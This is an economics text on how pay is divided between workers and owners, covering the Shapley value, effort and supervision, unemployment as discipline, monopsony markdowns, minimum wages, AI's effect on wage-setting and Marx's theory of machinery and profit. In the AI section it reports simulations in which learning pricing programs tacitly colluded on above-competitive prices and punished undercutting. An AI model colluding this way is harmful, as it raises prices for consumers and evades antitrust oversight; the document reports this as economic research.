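If the workers act as one bloc and the owners as another, the blocs can join in only two orders. Whichever joins first adds nothing and whichever joins second adds 1,000 units, so each bloc's Shapley value is the average, 500 units. The exponents in the production function don't affect this split. If output were 10 × *L*^0.75 × *K*^0.25, the workers would receive 750 units under marginal-product pay but still 500 under the Shapley value.

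The table shows the pay per worker when the two sides organise differently. Output is 1,000 units in every case.

| Who bargains | Labour's exponent 0.5 | Labour's exponent 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| One bloc of workers, one bloc of owners | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 separate workers, one owner | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| One bloc of workers, 100 separate owners | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Very many separate workers and owners | 5.0 | 7.5 |

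A single owner of all 100 machines is equally likely to join at any point in the order. When she joins, she adds whatever the workers already present can make with the machines. This averages about 665 units when labour's exponent is 0.5, and the 100 workers share the other 335. Shapley's own version has a landlord and landless peasants.

The last row matches marginal-product pay. When there are very many small participants, those who have already joined are nearly always a fair sample of the whole, with workers and machines in the usual proportion. Under constant returns, a worker adds as much to a small economy with that proportion as to a large one, so her average contribution equals her marginal product. (With the increasing returns of the earlier example, marginal-product pay would take 1,200 units out of 1,000. The Shapley value still gives 5 units for each worker and each machine,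 and uses up exactly the whole product.)

According to *Individual contribution and just compensation* (2009), the Shapley value is the only rule that divides the whole product, treats identical contributors alike, and makes each share depend only on that contributor's own effect on output. Anyone who finds those conditions fair has a better reason than Clark's own argument to accept marginal-product pay in a large competitive economy.

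However, the calculation takes ownership as given. In *Ownership and the Production Function*, Shapley and Shubik (1967) analyzed one simple technology under four ownership systems: feudalism, a capitalist with landless peasants, small landowners, and a village commune. The Shapley value can measure what an owner's consent is worth to the others only if the law requires them to get it.

The Shapley value can also differ a lot from the competitive outcome when there are few workers and machines. Suppose that each machine needs exactly one operator, that the pair makes 10 units, and that there are eight workers for seven machines. If people will work for any pay at all, competition for the seven jobs drives the wage to zero. Shapley solved the same problem for traders with left and right gloves, and his figures would give each worker 3.4 units and each machine owner 6.1. He pointed out that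 the side with the surplus could get two of its members to withdraw. With six workers for seven machines, the competitive wage would rise to 10 units, although output would fall from 70 units to 60.

Surplus workers reduce the Shapley value of the others too. In an example from the online post *Worked examples of Shapley values*, adding one worker whom the owner can't employ reduces each worker's value from $250 to $208.33. The employed workers' value falls because they are easier to replace, even though they produce as much as before.

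### A productive machine and its owner

The American economist Milton Friedman's version of the principle gave each person "what he and the instruments he owns produces", which includes income from property as well as from work. Marx had attacked this way of thinking in *Capital Vol. III*, where he called it the Trinity Formula. The formula treats capital as the natural source of profit, land as the source of rent and labour as the source of wages. Marx thought the three sources had about as much in common as "lawyer's fees, red beets and music".

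Part of Marx's objection depends on the labour theory of value. He argued that soil helps to grow wheat but adds nothing to its value, and a neoclassical economist can deny that. The rest doesn't depend on the theory. Fertile soil helps to grow the crop, but the landlord can collect rent because the law lets him keep others off the land. In Marx's image, the land gets up on its hind legs to demand a share of the crop, but the landlord takes the share and may squander it. Likewise, a machine adds 5 units a day whether its owner built it, inherited it or stole it.

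Ellerman makes a similar point about responsibility. The American economist Frank Knight said that "produce", in the theory of wages, means the same as "cause" in science. Ellerman replies that a gun is also one of the causes of a murder, but a court holds only the shooter responsible. Only people can be responsible for a product, so he concludes that those who work in a firm should jointly own everything it makes and owe for everything it uses up.

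At present the employer is in that position. She owns the whole product, and she owes wages even if an accident means nothing gets made. Ellerman adds that owning the equipment doesn't make someone the employer, because equipment can be rented. In the 1950s the carmaker Packard leased from Chrysler the Detroit plant that made its car bodies, so Packard owned the bodies although Chrysler owned the factory.

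His proposal would leave incomes unchanged if the 100 workers rented the 100 machines at 5 units each. The workers would own the 1,000 units of output, owe 500 in rent and keep 500, as they do now. They would gain control of the firm and its product, but the machines' owners would still receive their 500. Anyone who objects to that income has to argue about who should own the machines.

The best defences of owners' income point to something the owners do, such as saving. A worker who lives on 4 of her 5 units and puts the rest towards a new machine gives up consumption, and the machine will raise other people's wages as well as her own income. Marx treated the "risk and sacrifice" of lending as merely an edifying excuse, though he accepted in the same chapter that any society must set aside surplus labour for growth and for accidents. The defence is strong where owners did save. It doesn't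 cover land, which nobody saved up to make, and it covers inherited wealth only if the right to save includes the right to bequeath. It also doesn't justify paying a return of 5 units to someone who would have saved for 2, a gap like the one in Clark's account of labour.

Owners also bear risk. An owner with ten machines promises her workers 50 units a day before she knows what the product will sell for, and many workers prefer a steady wage. But workers may lose their jobs when sales are bad, and few can spread that risk over several employers. At most, the owners' risk justifies paying them more for a risky investment than for a safe one.

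The argument from incentives seems to me the hardest to answer. If a machine adds 5 units in one workshop and 7 in another, a rent of 6 will move it to the second, where it is more useful. Clark's own argument concerned the "honesty" of an economic system, meaning whether it gives people what they produce. He kept this separate from considerations like incentives, which bear on its "beneficence", meaning whether it makes people better off over time. A public agency could charge the same rents and divide the proceeds among everybody, so the incentive argument for charging rent does not by itself show that private owners should keep the money. The case for private ownership then depends on whether such an agency would choose and look after machines as well as people who lose money when they get it wrong.

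### Pareto efficiency and ownership

Two theorems connect competition with Pareto efficiency. Under the first, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if markets cover everything people care about and nobody can influence prices. The proof assumes that people always want a little more of something, so anything a person prefers to what she bought must cost more than she could afford. An arrangement that made somebody better off and nobody worse off would therefore cost more, at current prices, than everyone's combined income. But that income equals the value of what the economy produces, and profit-seeking firms already make that value as large as the economy's resources allow, so no such arrangement is possible.

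The second theorem is that competition can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome after a suitable redistribution of ownership, provided there are no increasing returns and people's preferences are well behaved. If a government gave each worker one of the 100 machines and everybody worked as before, output and the wage would stay the same, but each worker would take home 10 units instead of 5. Both outcomes are efficient, so we can't use efficiency to decide which is fair.

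The redistribution has to be one that nobody can avoid by acting differently. In practice, governments tax wages, profits and inheritances, and people may respond by working or saving less. That is a good argument against some redistribution, but it has no bearing on whether people deserved their original shares.

The theorems also hold only if workers deliver exactly the work they sold. *Post-Walrasian Economics* (2016) lists costless enforcement of contracts among the standard model's assumptions, along with complete markets, perfect information and full rationality.

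### Cheaper for the employer

A method is technically efficient if no other method makes the same output with less of one input and no more of the others. The least-cost method is the one with the lowest total cost at the prices the employer pays. A technically efficient method may not be the least-cost one, as Marx saw when he compared the price of a machine with the wages it saves instead of the labour it saves.

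Productivity can also rise without a gain in efficiency. An essay in ProMarket explains that Marx's employer buys a worker's time and must then get the work out of her. If ten workers make 120 units instead of 100 because an overseer makes them work a fifth harder for the same pay, output per paid hour rises by 20%, but output per unit of effort doesn't change. The employer's costs per unit fall and productivity statistics improve, but the workers may have lost more in exhaustion than the employer gained in goods.

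The American economist Stephen Marglin used this distinction to explain the rise of the factory. His *What Do Bosses Do?: The Origins and Functions of Hierarchy in Capitalist Production* (1974) challenged the usual view that factories replaced cottage industry because water- and steam-driven machines made them technically superior. John Wyatt and Lewis Paul had a spinning machine much like Richard Arkwright's decades before Arkwright succeeded, but their ventures failed. At a mill in Northampton in 1743, only four of the five frames ran regularly because there were rarely enough workers, and the manager hung handkerchiefs over the machines as prizes for the girls who spun most. Andrew Ure, a nineteenth-century champion of the factory, thought Arkwright's main difficulty was "training human beings to renounce their desultory habits of work".

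Marglin's best evidence comes from wool. Factories and cottages used the same spinning jenny well into the nineteenth century, and Benjamin Gott, a leading Yorkshire manufacturer, made a satisfactory profit for 25 years without using power for spinning or weaving. Factories could therefore be profitable without better machines than cottages had. This doesn't show that machines mattered little in cotton spinning, and some historians think Marglin misread the record. Handloom workshops also existed, but the study Marglin cites found that they were never the main way of weaving cotton.

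In *The Production Process in a Competitive Economy*, Bowles (1985) models the firm around the conflict between employers and workers over effort. Such a conflict can affect the choice of technique. In an invented example, ten skilled workers who organise their own work would make 110 units a day, but they would be hard to replace and could hold out for 6.5 units each, leaving the owner 45. If she divides the work into simple tasks under an overseer, they make only 100 units, but she can pay them 5 each and keep 50. She chooses the second method, so output is 10 units a day lower. Both sides would be better off with the first method and a wage of 5.5, but the owner knows that the workers could demand more once that method was in place.

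If controlling workers costs firms so much, firms run by workers should do better. Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis argued that a democratic firm uses fewer inputs per unit of output than a similar capitalist one, and then asked why democratic firms had not outcompeted the others. Their answer was that lenders can't fully control the risks borrowers take, just as employers can't fully control effort, and workers seldom have enough wealth to reassure lenders. *The labor-managed firm, Herbert Gintis, and me* reports that their model suggested worker-run firms would have advantages in the labour market. Such firms could still lose out if they can't borrow. Competition would then select firms partly by their ability to raise capital, so the survival of capitalist firms would be weak evidence that they waste less.

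### Unemployment and discipline

Mainstream economists have their own model of how employers get work out of the time they buy. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984), employers can't watch everybody all the time, and they can punish shirking only by dismissal. With full employment, a dismissed worker could find an identical job at once, so she would have nothing to lose and everybody would shirk.

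Let *w* be the daily wage, *e* what a day's effort costs a worker (in units of output), and *z* the daily unemployment benefit. Let *q* be the chance per day that her employer catches her if she shirks, *b* the chance that she loses her job for some other reason, *a* the chance that an unemployed person finds work, and *d* the rate at which workers discount the future. A job makes her better off than unemployment by *w* − *e* − *z* each day, and its total advantage to her is

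(*w* − *e* − *z*) / (*a* + *b* + *d*)

By shirking she saves *e* but runs a risk *q* of losing this advantage, so she works only if *q* times the advantage is at least *e*. When unemployment is steady, as many people find jobs as lose them, which makes *a* + *b* equal to *b*/*u*, where *u* is the unemployment rate. The no-shirking condition is therefore

*w* ≥ *z* + *e* + (*e*/*q*) × (*b*/*u* + *d*)

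As unemployment approaches zero, the wage needed to prevent shirking rises without limit.

Suppose that in the 100-worker economy, workers need 4 units to make up for a day's effort, an employer has a 2.5% chance each day of catching a shirker, and 0.1% of jobs end each day for other reasons. Unemployed people receive no benefits, and workers value future wages as much as present ones. At 5% unemployment, owners would have to pay 7.2 units to prevent shirking, far more than the last worker adds. At 12%, they need to pay only about 5.3, and at that wage they want 88 workers, so this is the equilibrium. The other 12 people would gladly work for less, but an employer who hired them at 5 units would expect them to shirk. If employers became twice as likely to catch shirkers, unemployment would fall to about 7% and the wage to about 5.2.

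The wage still equals the marginal product of labour, as in the efficiency-wage example earlier, but whether the outcome is Pareto efficient depends on who owns the machines. Suppose the government taxed away all the owners' income and used it to subsidise wages. Employment would rise from 88 to about 97, and output minus the cost of effort would rise from about 586 units to about 597. If the workers owned the machines in equal shares, they could all expect to gain, so the original outcome was inefficient. If ten other people owned the machines, those ten would lose their whole income, so the original outcome would count as Pareto efficient even though it produced less. Shapiro and Stiglitz note that efficiency cannot be separated from distribution here, as it usually is.

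They also consider firms that choose how closely to supervise workers. With constant returns, these firms spend too much on monitoring, because each treats supervision as its only way to reduce shirking and ignores how its hiring affects discipline at other firms. This gives some support from mainstream economics to the claim that profitable control can be wasteful, though the model's remedy of taxing monitoring would also reduce employment.

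Marx's reserve army has a similar effect, since in both theories workers are easier to manage when other people are out of work. But Marx's unemployed hold wages down by competing for jobs, whereas in Shapiro and Stiglitz's theory employers turn down people who offer to work for less. Marx also thought that capitalists keep replenishing the reserve army by introducing machinery, while Shapiro and Stiglitz's unemployment would exist even if technology never changed. Nor do employers as a class have any reason to want unemployment in their theory. Each firm pays enough to keep its own workers from shirking, which leaves fewer jobs than workers.

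Workers could avoid this unemployment by depositing a bond with their employer, which they would lose if caught shirking. Shapiro and Stiglitz say this rarely happens because an employer could falsely accuse an honest worker and keep the money, and because most workers have too little wealth to post a bond. Marx argued that people have to sell their labour power because of this same lack of property.

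## Exploitation as pay below marginal product

Neoclassical economists also use the word "exploitation", but for underpayment that competition between employers would remove. In the early twentieth century the English economist Arthur Pigou defined it as paying workers less than the value of their marginal product. He distinguished this from wages that are unfair because the workers would produce more elsewhere. For example, a weaver in a declining town who adds 3 units a day and earns all 3 is not exploited in this sense, even if she would add 5 in the city.

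Joan Robinson explained how a gap between pay and marginal product could last, and introduced the word "monopsony" for an employer's power over wages. In *Monopsonistic Exploitation of Labour* (1969), a chapter first published in 1933, she traced the gap to a supply of labour "imperfectly elastic to the unit of control", meaning that an employer who wants more workers has to offer higher wages. According to *Exploitation*, a summary of her argument, she thought unions or the state could remedy it by giving workers and employers equal bargaining power.

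Robinson valued the marginal product at the price of the goods, so her measure also includes the effect of monopoly in the market where the firm sells. Card (2022), in *Who Set Your Wage?*, calls the result a "double wedge":

wage ÷ value of marginal product = (*d* − 1)/*d* × *e*/(1 + *e*)

Here *d* is the elasticity of demand for the firm's product, and *e* is the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, meaning the percentage by which its workforce grows if it alone raises pay by 1%. If *d* is 5 and *e* is 4, both fractions are 0.8 and workers get 64% of the value they add at the margin. Only the second fraction reflects the firm's power over wages. Economists now usually isolate it by comparing the wage with the marginal revenue product, which already allows for the lower price a firm must accept to sell more.

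### The monopsony rule

Suppose a firm employs *L* workers at a wage *w*. To hire one more, it must pay her *w* and also raise everybody else's pay by *w*/(*eL*), which costs *w*/*e* in total. One more worker therefore costs *w* × (1 + *e*)/*e*. The firm hires until this equals her marginal revenue product, so

wage ÷ marginal revenue product = *e*/(1 + *e*)

The wage is 80% of marginal product when the elasticity is 4, and 50% when it is 1. As *e* rises without limit, the wage approaches 100% of marginal product, as it would be under perfect competition.

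In the 100-worker economy, suppose ten owners have ten machines each, and workers care which owner they work for, perhaps because they live closer to one than another. If *e* is 4, each owner employs ten people at 4 units a day. An eleventh would add 4.9 units, more than her wage. But the owner would have to pay all eleven about 4.1 units each, raising the wage bill from 40 units to about 45. The eleventh worker would cost more than she adds, so the wage stays at 4 units although the marginal product is 5.

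Azar and Marinescu (2024), in *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market*, give three reasons why workers don't all leave when pay falls slightly: there may be few other employers, other jobs may suit them less, and they may not know what other jobs are available. On a large American jobs website, distance alone accounted for 18% of the variation in how attractive jobs were to applicants. Card cites an estimate that vacancies in the average American labour market, defined by occupation and commuting area, are as concentrated as they would be if 2.3 equal-sized employers were recruiting.

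### A markdown inside Marx's surplus

With 100 people working at a wage of 4, the owners keep 6 of the 10 units that each worker produces on average. Marx would count all 6 as surplus, which makes his rate of exploitation 150%. A neoclassical economist would count only the markdown of 1 unit as exploitation. The other 5 are the marginal product of a machine, which the machine's owner would still receive under competition. The table holds employment at 100 and adds a case in which a union wins a wage of 6.

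| Units per worker a day | Monopsony | Competition | Strong union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Competitive return to a machine | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Markdown | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Marx's surplus | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Marx's rate of exploitation | 150% | 100% | 67% |

Ending monopsony would bring Marx's rate down to 100%, not to zero. To eliminate the other 5 units of surplus, somebody would have to change who owns the machines or who receives their income. (Pigou's rate of exploitation, the markdown divided by the wage, is 25% in the monopsony case, so two economists could report very different "rates of exploitation" for the same workplace.)

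A Marxist can accept that the markdown is real. It is one way the relative power of workers and employers affects the wage. If the customary standard of living costs 5 units, a wage of 4 is also below the value of labour power.

In the union case, machines earn 4 units and add 5, so by Pigou's definition the workers exploit the machines' owners. *The Nature of Labors Vulnerability to Exploitation* (2024) notes that the definition can apply to any input, and asks why labour is more vulnerable than the others. Part of the answer must be that a machine has no home or family, so its owner can move it wherever it earns a slightly higher rent.

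A markdown doesn't always make an economy less efficient. In the example, all 100 people work whether the wage is 4 or 5, and output is 1,000 units either way. *Labor Market Monopsony* (Kline, 2025) explains that markdowns can be fully efficient if they come only from the difficulty of finding other jobs. Markdowns that come from differences in taste can reduce efficiency, because employers don't know how much each person likes a job and so set wages that put off some people who would have been more productive there. *Labor Market Power* (Berger, Herkenhoff and Mongey, 2022) fits a model with large employers and varied jobs to American data, and estimates that employers' power reduces output by 20.9%. Much of the loss in the model arises because the most productive firms keep their workforces small to hold down pay.

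### When a minimum wage adds jobs

Suppose one owner with ten machines is the only employer in a remote valley, so anyone she doesn't hire stays at home. She faces the same elasticity of 4 and employs ten people at a wage of 4. If the law sets a minimum wage of 4.2, twelve people want to work for her. She already has to pay everyone 4.2, so hiring the eleventh and twelfth no longer means raising anyone else's pay. Each adds more than 4.2 units, so she hires both.

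| Minimum wage | People who would take the job | Workers she would want | Employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (she pays 4) | 10 | – | 10 |
| 4.2 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| 4.3 | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| 5 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 50 | 7 | 7 |

Raising the minimum wage creates jobs up to about 4.3 units, because the number of willing workers limits employment. Above that, further increases reduce employment, because the limit is now the number of workers the employer wants. At 6 units, the usual objection that minimum wages reduce employment is correct.

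The evidence partly fits this pattern. Popp, of Germany's Institute for Employment Research, found that minimum wages in particular German industries reduced employment where many employers competed for workers and increased it where very few did. Azar and Marinescu describe a study that found Germany's 2015 national minimum wage raised pay without reducing employment. Workers' moves to larger, better-paying firms accounted for 17% of the wage gain.

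But Faia, Lochner and Schoefer (2026), in *Monopsony, Markdowns, and Minimum Wages*, used the same reform to test the theory more directly. If a minimum wage stops employers from using their power, the gap between marginal product and pay should close by a predictable amount. The measured gap moved by at most a quarter of that amount. They suggest four possible explanations: markdowns may mostly reflect something other than monopsony, economists may measure them badly, minimum wages may cause widespread labour shortages, or the standard model may be incomplete. Any of these would make the estimates below harder to interpret.

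### How large is the gap?

Nobody observes a marginal revenue product directly, so most researchers estimate *e* and assume that employers follow the monopsony rule. The ideal method is to vary pay at random, as Mexico's government did when it offered different salaries at different recruitment sites for the same public job. Applicants' responses implied an elasticity of about 2.1. Even a good experiment like this leaves a wide range of estimates. If 2.1 is the whole elasticity, a profit-maximising employer would pay 68% of the marginal revenue product. Card doubles the elasticity to 4.2, because higher pay also stops people from leaving, which raises the share to about 80%.

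Other researchers estimate marginal products from firms' accounts. Suppose 1% more labour raises a plant's output by 0.33%, and wages are 20% of its revenue. Dividing 0.33 by 0.20 gives 1.65. Suppose also that 1% more materials raises output by 0.55%, and materials are 50% of revenue. Dividing 0.55 by 0.50 gives 1.1. If the plant has no power over the price of materials, the 1.1 reflects its power over the price of its own product. Dividing 1.65 by 1.1 gives 1.5, so the marginal revenue product of labour is one and a half times the wage.

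Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein applied this method to American manufacturing plants from 1976 to 2014 in *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (2022). The average ratio of marginal revenue product to wage was 1.53, so a worker earned about 65 cents of each extra dollar she brought in. Felipe and McCombie argued that production functions estimated from money values may only recover an accounting identity. If that were all these estimates recovered, each input's estimated effect on output would equal its share of revenue and the ratio would be 1. Something else must therefore explain the higher ratio, though part of it could be error.

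*Monopsony in Labor Markets* (Sokolova and Sorensen, 2021), the first large survey of elasticities, collected 1,320 estimates from 53 studies. Direct estimates, which measure how employment responds to wages, were much smaller than estimates made by measuring how wages respond to employment and inverting the result. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) puts the median of the direct estimates at 1.4, which implies that workers get 58% of their marginal product. After corrections, the implied wage is only about 12% below marginal product. Sokolova and Sorensen suggest that institutions such as minimum wages and unions keep employers from using much of their power.

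*Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) extended the survey to 73 studies and found a median elasticity of 1.9. The last column of the table applies the monopsony rule to the paper's median for each method.

| Method | Studies | Median *e* | Implied wage, % of marginal revenue product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with pay | 7 | 2.13 | 68 |
| Outside changes in one firm's pay | 16 | 1.42 | 59 |
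| Changes in demand for a firm's product | 9 | 3.87 | 79 |
| Production functions | 6 | 2.23 | 69 |
| Comparisons without such changes | 26 | 1.48 | 60 |
| Calibrated models | 5 | 1.73 | 63 |

Estimates vary partly because people need time to change jobs. In one study the elasticity was between 1 and 2 in the short run and between 4 and 6 in the long run. Studies of product demand may overstate *e* because a firm that wins a big contract may attract workers by advertising more jobs or improving conditions, as well as by raising pay.

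The elasticity also measures only an employer's power, not how much of it she uses. An employer who must pay a high minimum wage, or who pays more to get better work, may have a low *e* and still pay close to the full marginal revenue product. That may help explain why, as Kline notes, many estimates imply implausibly large profits. Azar and Marinescu conclude that most studies put wages between 67% and 87% of marginal revenue product. That summary is reasonable, but the German test is a good reason not to attribute the whole gap to monopsony.

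Economists disagree about the trend too. Yeh and colleagues found that markdowns in American manufacturing shrank from the late 1970s to the early 2000s and then grew sharply. Bardóczy, Bornstein and Salgado (2026), in *Monopsony Power and the Transmission of Monetary Policy*, assume that American employers' power has declined since the 1980s. The manufacturing data end in 2014, too early to show any effect of generative AI.

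### AI and the power to set pay

Caldwell and colleagues say economists have neglected several subjects, including changes in monopsony power over time, collusion, and the details of how firms set wages. All three matter for AI, so most of what economists can say about it comes from theory and from evidence on related subjects.

Online platforms give some idea of how workers respond when a firm varies pay from one worker to the next. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for small payments, researchers offered between 5 and 15 cents an image at random and found a labor supply elasticity of only about 0.1, so the market was not competitive even though thousands of people posted tasks there. In experiments at Uber, which raised some drivers' earnings per trip by 10% to 50% for a week, drivers who could also work for its rival Lyft responded much more strongly than those who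 could not, which suggests that an outside option limits an employer's power only if workers can use it.

Software that predicts the lowest wage each applicant will accept would remove the employer's main reason for hiring too few people. If the valley owner knew that figure for everyone, she could hire each extra person without raising anyone else's pay. She would employ thirteen people instead of ten, and output would rise from 100 units to 114. But pay would range from 2.2 to 4.3 units, and the original ten would get 33 units between them instead of 40. Marx's rate of exploitation would stay at about 150%. Employment would match the level under the best minimum wage, but none of the thirteen would be noticeably better off than if they had stayed at home. Kline treats such complete knowledge as a theoretical extreme. AI could bring employers closer to it, though workers could also use AI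 to find out what others earn and where else they could work.

Pricing software might also learn to avoid competition. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of language models that set prices, describes earlier simulations in which two learning programs, with no instruction to cooperate, settled on prices above the competitive level and punished each other for undercutting. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, which such programs never make. These results concern product prices, and collusion is harder with more firms. But employers have colluded over workers without software. Lucasfilm and Pixar agreed in the 1980s not to bid for each other's staff, and the arrangement spread to other technology firms and lasted until 2008.

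AI can weaken workers' outside options by automating the jobs they might otherwise leave for. In the standard model of a few large employers, *e* equals the elasticity of labour supply to the whole market divided by the firm's share of employment. With five equal employers and a market elasticity of 0.8, *e* is 4 and the wage is 80% of marginal revenue product. If one of the five automates and stops hiring, *e* falls to 3.2 and the wage to 76%, even if the other four never use AI. The effect of outside options on pay is easier to see after mass layoffs. In German data that Azar and Marinescu discuss, workers whose outside options were about one standard deviation better earned 10% more a year later, as a share of their old pay, than others from the same layoff.

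Market power among sellers of AI can also affect wages, even when employers have no power over them. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a monopoly seller that supplies less AI than competing sellers would. In that model, workers whose skills complement AI earn less than they would under competition, and workers whom AI can replace earn more.

The monopsony rule also implies that an owner may replace workers with AI even when AI costs more than their wage, and that a minimum wage can prevent this. Suppose AI can do a worker's job in the valley for 4.5 units a day. That is more than the wage of 4, but less than the 5 units it costs the owner to hire one more worker, because she must raise everybody's pay to do so. She will cut her workforce to about seven, lower the wage to about 3.7 units, and use AI for the work of five more. With a minimum wage of 4.3, she would employ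 thirteen people and no AI, because each extra person would cost only 4.3 units. With a minimum wage of 5, she would use AI for all the work.

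## Machinery and AI in Marx's theory

In Marx's theory, an owner who replaces workers with machines gets rid of the only source of surplus value. Marx explained why individual owners do so anyway, and argued that the rate of profit tends to fall when they all do.

### When a machine is worth buying

A machine, like other constant capital, passes on only its own value to the product, but it can still make the product much cheaper. Marx calculated, in the chapter on machinery in the first volume of *Capital*, that hand spinners would need 27,000 hours to spin 366 pounds of cotton, while workers on self-acting mules needed 150. The machine's wear and tear makes up a larger share of the yarn's value than the wear and tear of hand tools did, but the yarn's total value is much lower. A machine also loses value, which Marx called "moral depreciation", as soon as someone can reproduce it more cheaply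 or build a better one.

Suppose weavers need 200 hours to make a batch of cloth by hand, and their wages buy goods that took 100 hours to make. If we ignore the yarn and measure everything in hours of labour, the owner spends 100 and sells the cloth for 200, so the rate of exploitation and the rate of profit are both 100%. Now suppose he could buy a loom that took 60 hours of labour to make, lasts for one batch and replaces 100 hours of weaving. The loom would save society 40 hours, but the owner pays only 50 for the weaving it replaces, so it would raise his costs and he doesn't buy it. He would buy it if wages for those 100 hours rose above 60.

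Marx gave the example of a stone-breaking machine, invented by Americans, that English employers didn't use because they paid stone-breakers so little. He also noted that woollen manufacturers replaced children with machines only after the Factory Acts limited children's hours. An employer then needed two sets of children to fill a day, and their parents refused to accept lower pay for half-time work. In an invented case in *Capital Vol. III Part III*, a machine halves the workers' labour on each article, but its wear adds as much to the cost as it saves in wages. The article would contain a shilling's less labour in total, but it would still cost 20 shillings to make, so the capitalist has no reason to change.

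A neoclassical employer would compare the same two costs, but a neoclassical economist might not consider rejecting the loom wasteful. At the same wage, the loom's makers earn only 30 for their 60 hours. The other 30 is profit on money that someone had to advance before the weaving began. Whether society loses by rejecting the loom therefore depends on whether that profit pays for a real cost, such as waiting.

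### From one owner's gain to lower profits

Now suppose the loom embodies only 40 hours. The first owner to buy one spends 40 on it and 50 on wages, and can still sell his cloth for 200. His profit rises from 100 to 110, and his rate of profit from 100% to 122%. This is consistent with Marx's statement that "no capitalist ever voluntarily introduces a new method of production" that lowers his own rate of profit.

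Competitors then buy looms too. A batch now contains 140 hours of labour, 40 from the loom and 100 from the weavers, and competition pushes its price down towards 140. If wages still take up half of the weavers' hours, an owner earns 50 on an outlay of 90, or 56%. Returning to hand weaving would earn him only 40% at that price.

Wages may no longer take up half of those hours, because cheaper cloth lets employers pay less without reducing workers' standard of living. In his earlier chapters, Marx calls the resulting gain to employers relative surplus value. If workers bought only cloth, the wage for 100 hours could fall from 50 to 35 and still buy as much cloth as before.

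Owners can also get more labour from the workers who remain. A machine that runs 16 hours a day for seven and a half years makes as much as one that runs 8 hours a day for fifteen, but its owner gets the surplus in half the time, with less risk that a better machine will make it obsolete. Marx quoted a cotton magnate who said that a labourer who lays down his spade makes eighteen pence of capital useless, while a worker who leaves the mill makes £100,000 of capital useless. When Parliament limited working hours, owners made work more intense, for example by running machines faster, so that ten hours could create as much value as twelve had before.

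### Whether displaced workers find new jobs

James Mill, John Stuart Mill and other economists had argued that machinery necessarily frees enough capital to employ the workers it displaces. Marx replied with the example of a carpet factory that spends £3,000 a year on materials and £3,000 on wages for 100 workers. The owner dismisses 50 of them and spends the £1,500 he paid them on machinery, so no capital is freed to employ them. If the machines cost only £1,000, he has £500 left, enough to employ about 16 of the 50, or fewer if they need materials.

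Making the machines creates jobs, but fewer than the machines eliminate, because the £1,500 must also cover the machine-maker's materials and profit. Since the machines last for years, the machine-makers have steady work only if one carpet manufacturer after another replaces workers with machines. The 50 dismissed carpet-makers also stop buying £1,500 worth of food and clothes, so the people who produce those goods may lose their jobs.

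This answers the claim that re-employment is automatic, but it doesn't show that displaced workers stay unemployed. Marx held the output of carpets fixed in the example. If carpets became cheaper, people might buy more of them or spend the savings on something else. Marx accepted that employment could grow if capital grew fast enough. In another of his examples, £500 of capital employs 300 people before mechanisation and 100 after. Capital must then triple to restore the lost jobs, and at £2,000 it employs 400.

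Marx was sceptical about the jobs that new industries would provide. In the 1861 census for England and Wales, he found only 94,145 people working in gas, telegraphy, photography, steam navigation and railways combined. The same census counted 1,208,648 servants, slightly more than the workers in textile factories and mines combined. The count was fair for 1861 but a poor guide to the next century, when industries that didn't yet exist came to employ millions.

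### The falling rate of profit

Marx's simplest formula for the rate of profit is *s*/(*c* + *v*). Dividing the top and bottom by *v* gives

rate of profit = (*s*/*v*) / (1 + *c*/*v*)

so it rises with the rate of exploitation and falls with the organic composition of capital.

| *c*/*v* | Rate of profit if *s*/*v* is 100% | If *s*/*v* is 150% | If *s*/*v* is 250% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 125% |
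| 2 | 33% | 50% | 83% |
| 3 | 25% | 38% | 63% |
| 4 | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The column for 100% uses the figures in *Capital Vol. III*, where Marx called the fall in the rate of profit a law of capitalist production. But if the rate of exploitation rises from 100% to 250% while *c*/*v* rises from 1 to 4, the rate of profit stays at 50%. Total profit can also grow while the rate falls. In one of Marx's examples, profit rises from 2 million to 3 million while the capital invested triples, so the rate falls from 33% to 17%.

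Marx thought that higher exploitation could slow the fall in the rate of profit but not prevent it. Two workers who each work 12 hours can't provide as much surplus labour as 24 workers who each provide two hours of it, even if the two "could live on air". Surplus value can't exceed the labour that workers perform, *v* + *s*, so the rate of profit must be below (*v* + *s*)/*c*. If constant capital is ten times the labour performed in a year, the annual rate of profit must be below 10% however little workers earn.

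But that limit falls towards zero only if constant capital keeps growing relative to the labour performed. If each worker handles twice as many machines and each machine takes half as much labour to make, constant capital per worker doesn't change. *Marxism, Logic and the Rate of Profit* (2020) sets out a proof of the law. The proof assumes that *c*/*v* rises without bound while the rate of exploitation, *s*/*v*, stays below some maximum, and the paper finds both assumptions doubtful. Workers who use a lot of machinery are very productive, so the rate of exploitation might rise without bound too.

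Marx himself thought it harder to explain why profits had fallen so little than why they fell. In the *Capital Vol. III Part III* chapter on counteracting influences, he listed six reasons:

- Owners exploit workers more intensively.
- Wages fall below the value of labour power.
- Machines and materials become cheaper.
- Unemployed people provide cheap labour for new industries that use little machinery.
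- Foreign trade lowers the cost of materials and of workers' necessities.
- Shareholders in very capital-intensive businesses such as railways accept low dividends, so these businesses don't pull down the general rate.

Several of these result from the same productivity growth that causes the fall, because it raises *c*/*v* but also makes machines and wage goods cheaper. Marx gave no rule for which effect is stronger, so without further assumptions his theory is consistent with either a rise or a fall in the rate of profit.

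### Okishio's theorem

In 1961 Nobuo Okishio proved that production methods owners adopt to cut costs can't lower the general rate of profit if real wages stay the same.

Kliman (2005), in *The Okishio Theorem*, lists the theorem's premises. There are several industries, each makes one product, and labour is the only input that nobody produces. At the start, prices are steady and every industry earns the same rate of profit. Owners adopt a method only if it costs less at current prices, and afterwards competition makes profit rates equal again. The real wage is the same everywhere and doesn't change. Under these premises, the new rate of profit can't be lower than the old one, and it is higher if the improvement is in an industry whose product every other industry needs, directly or indirectly.

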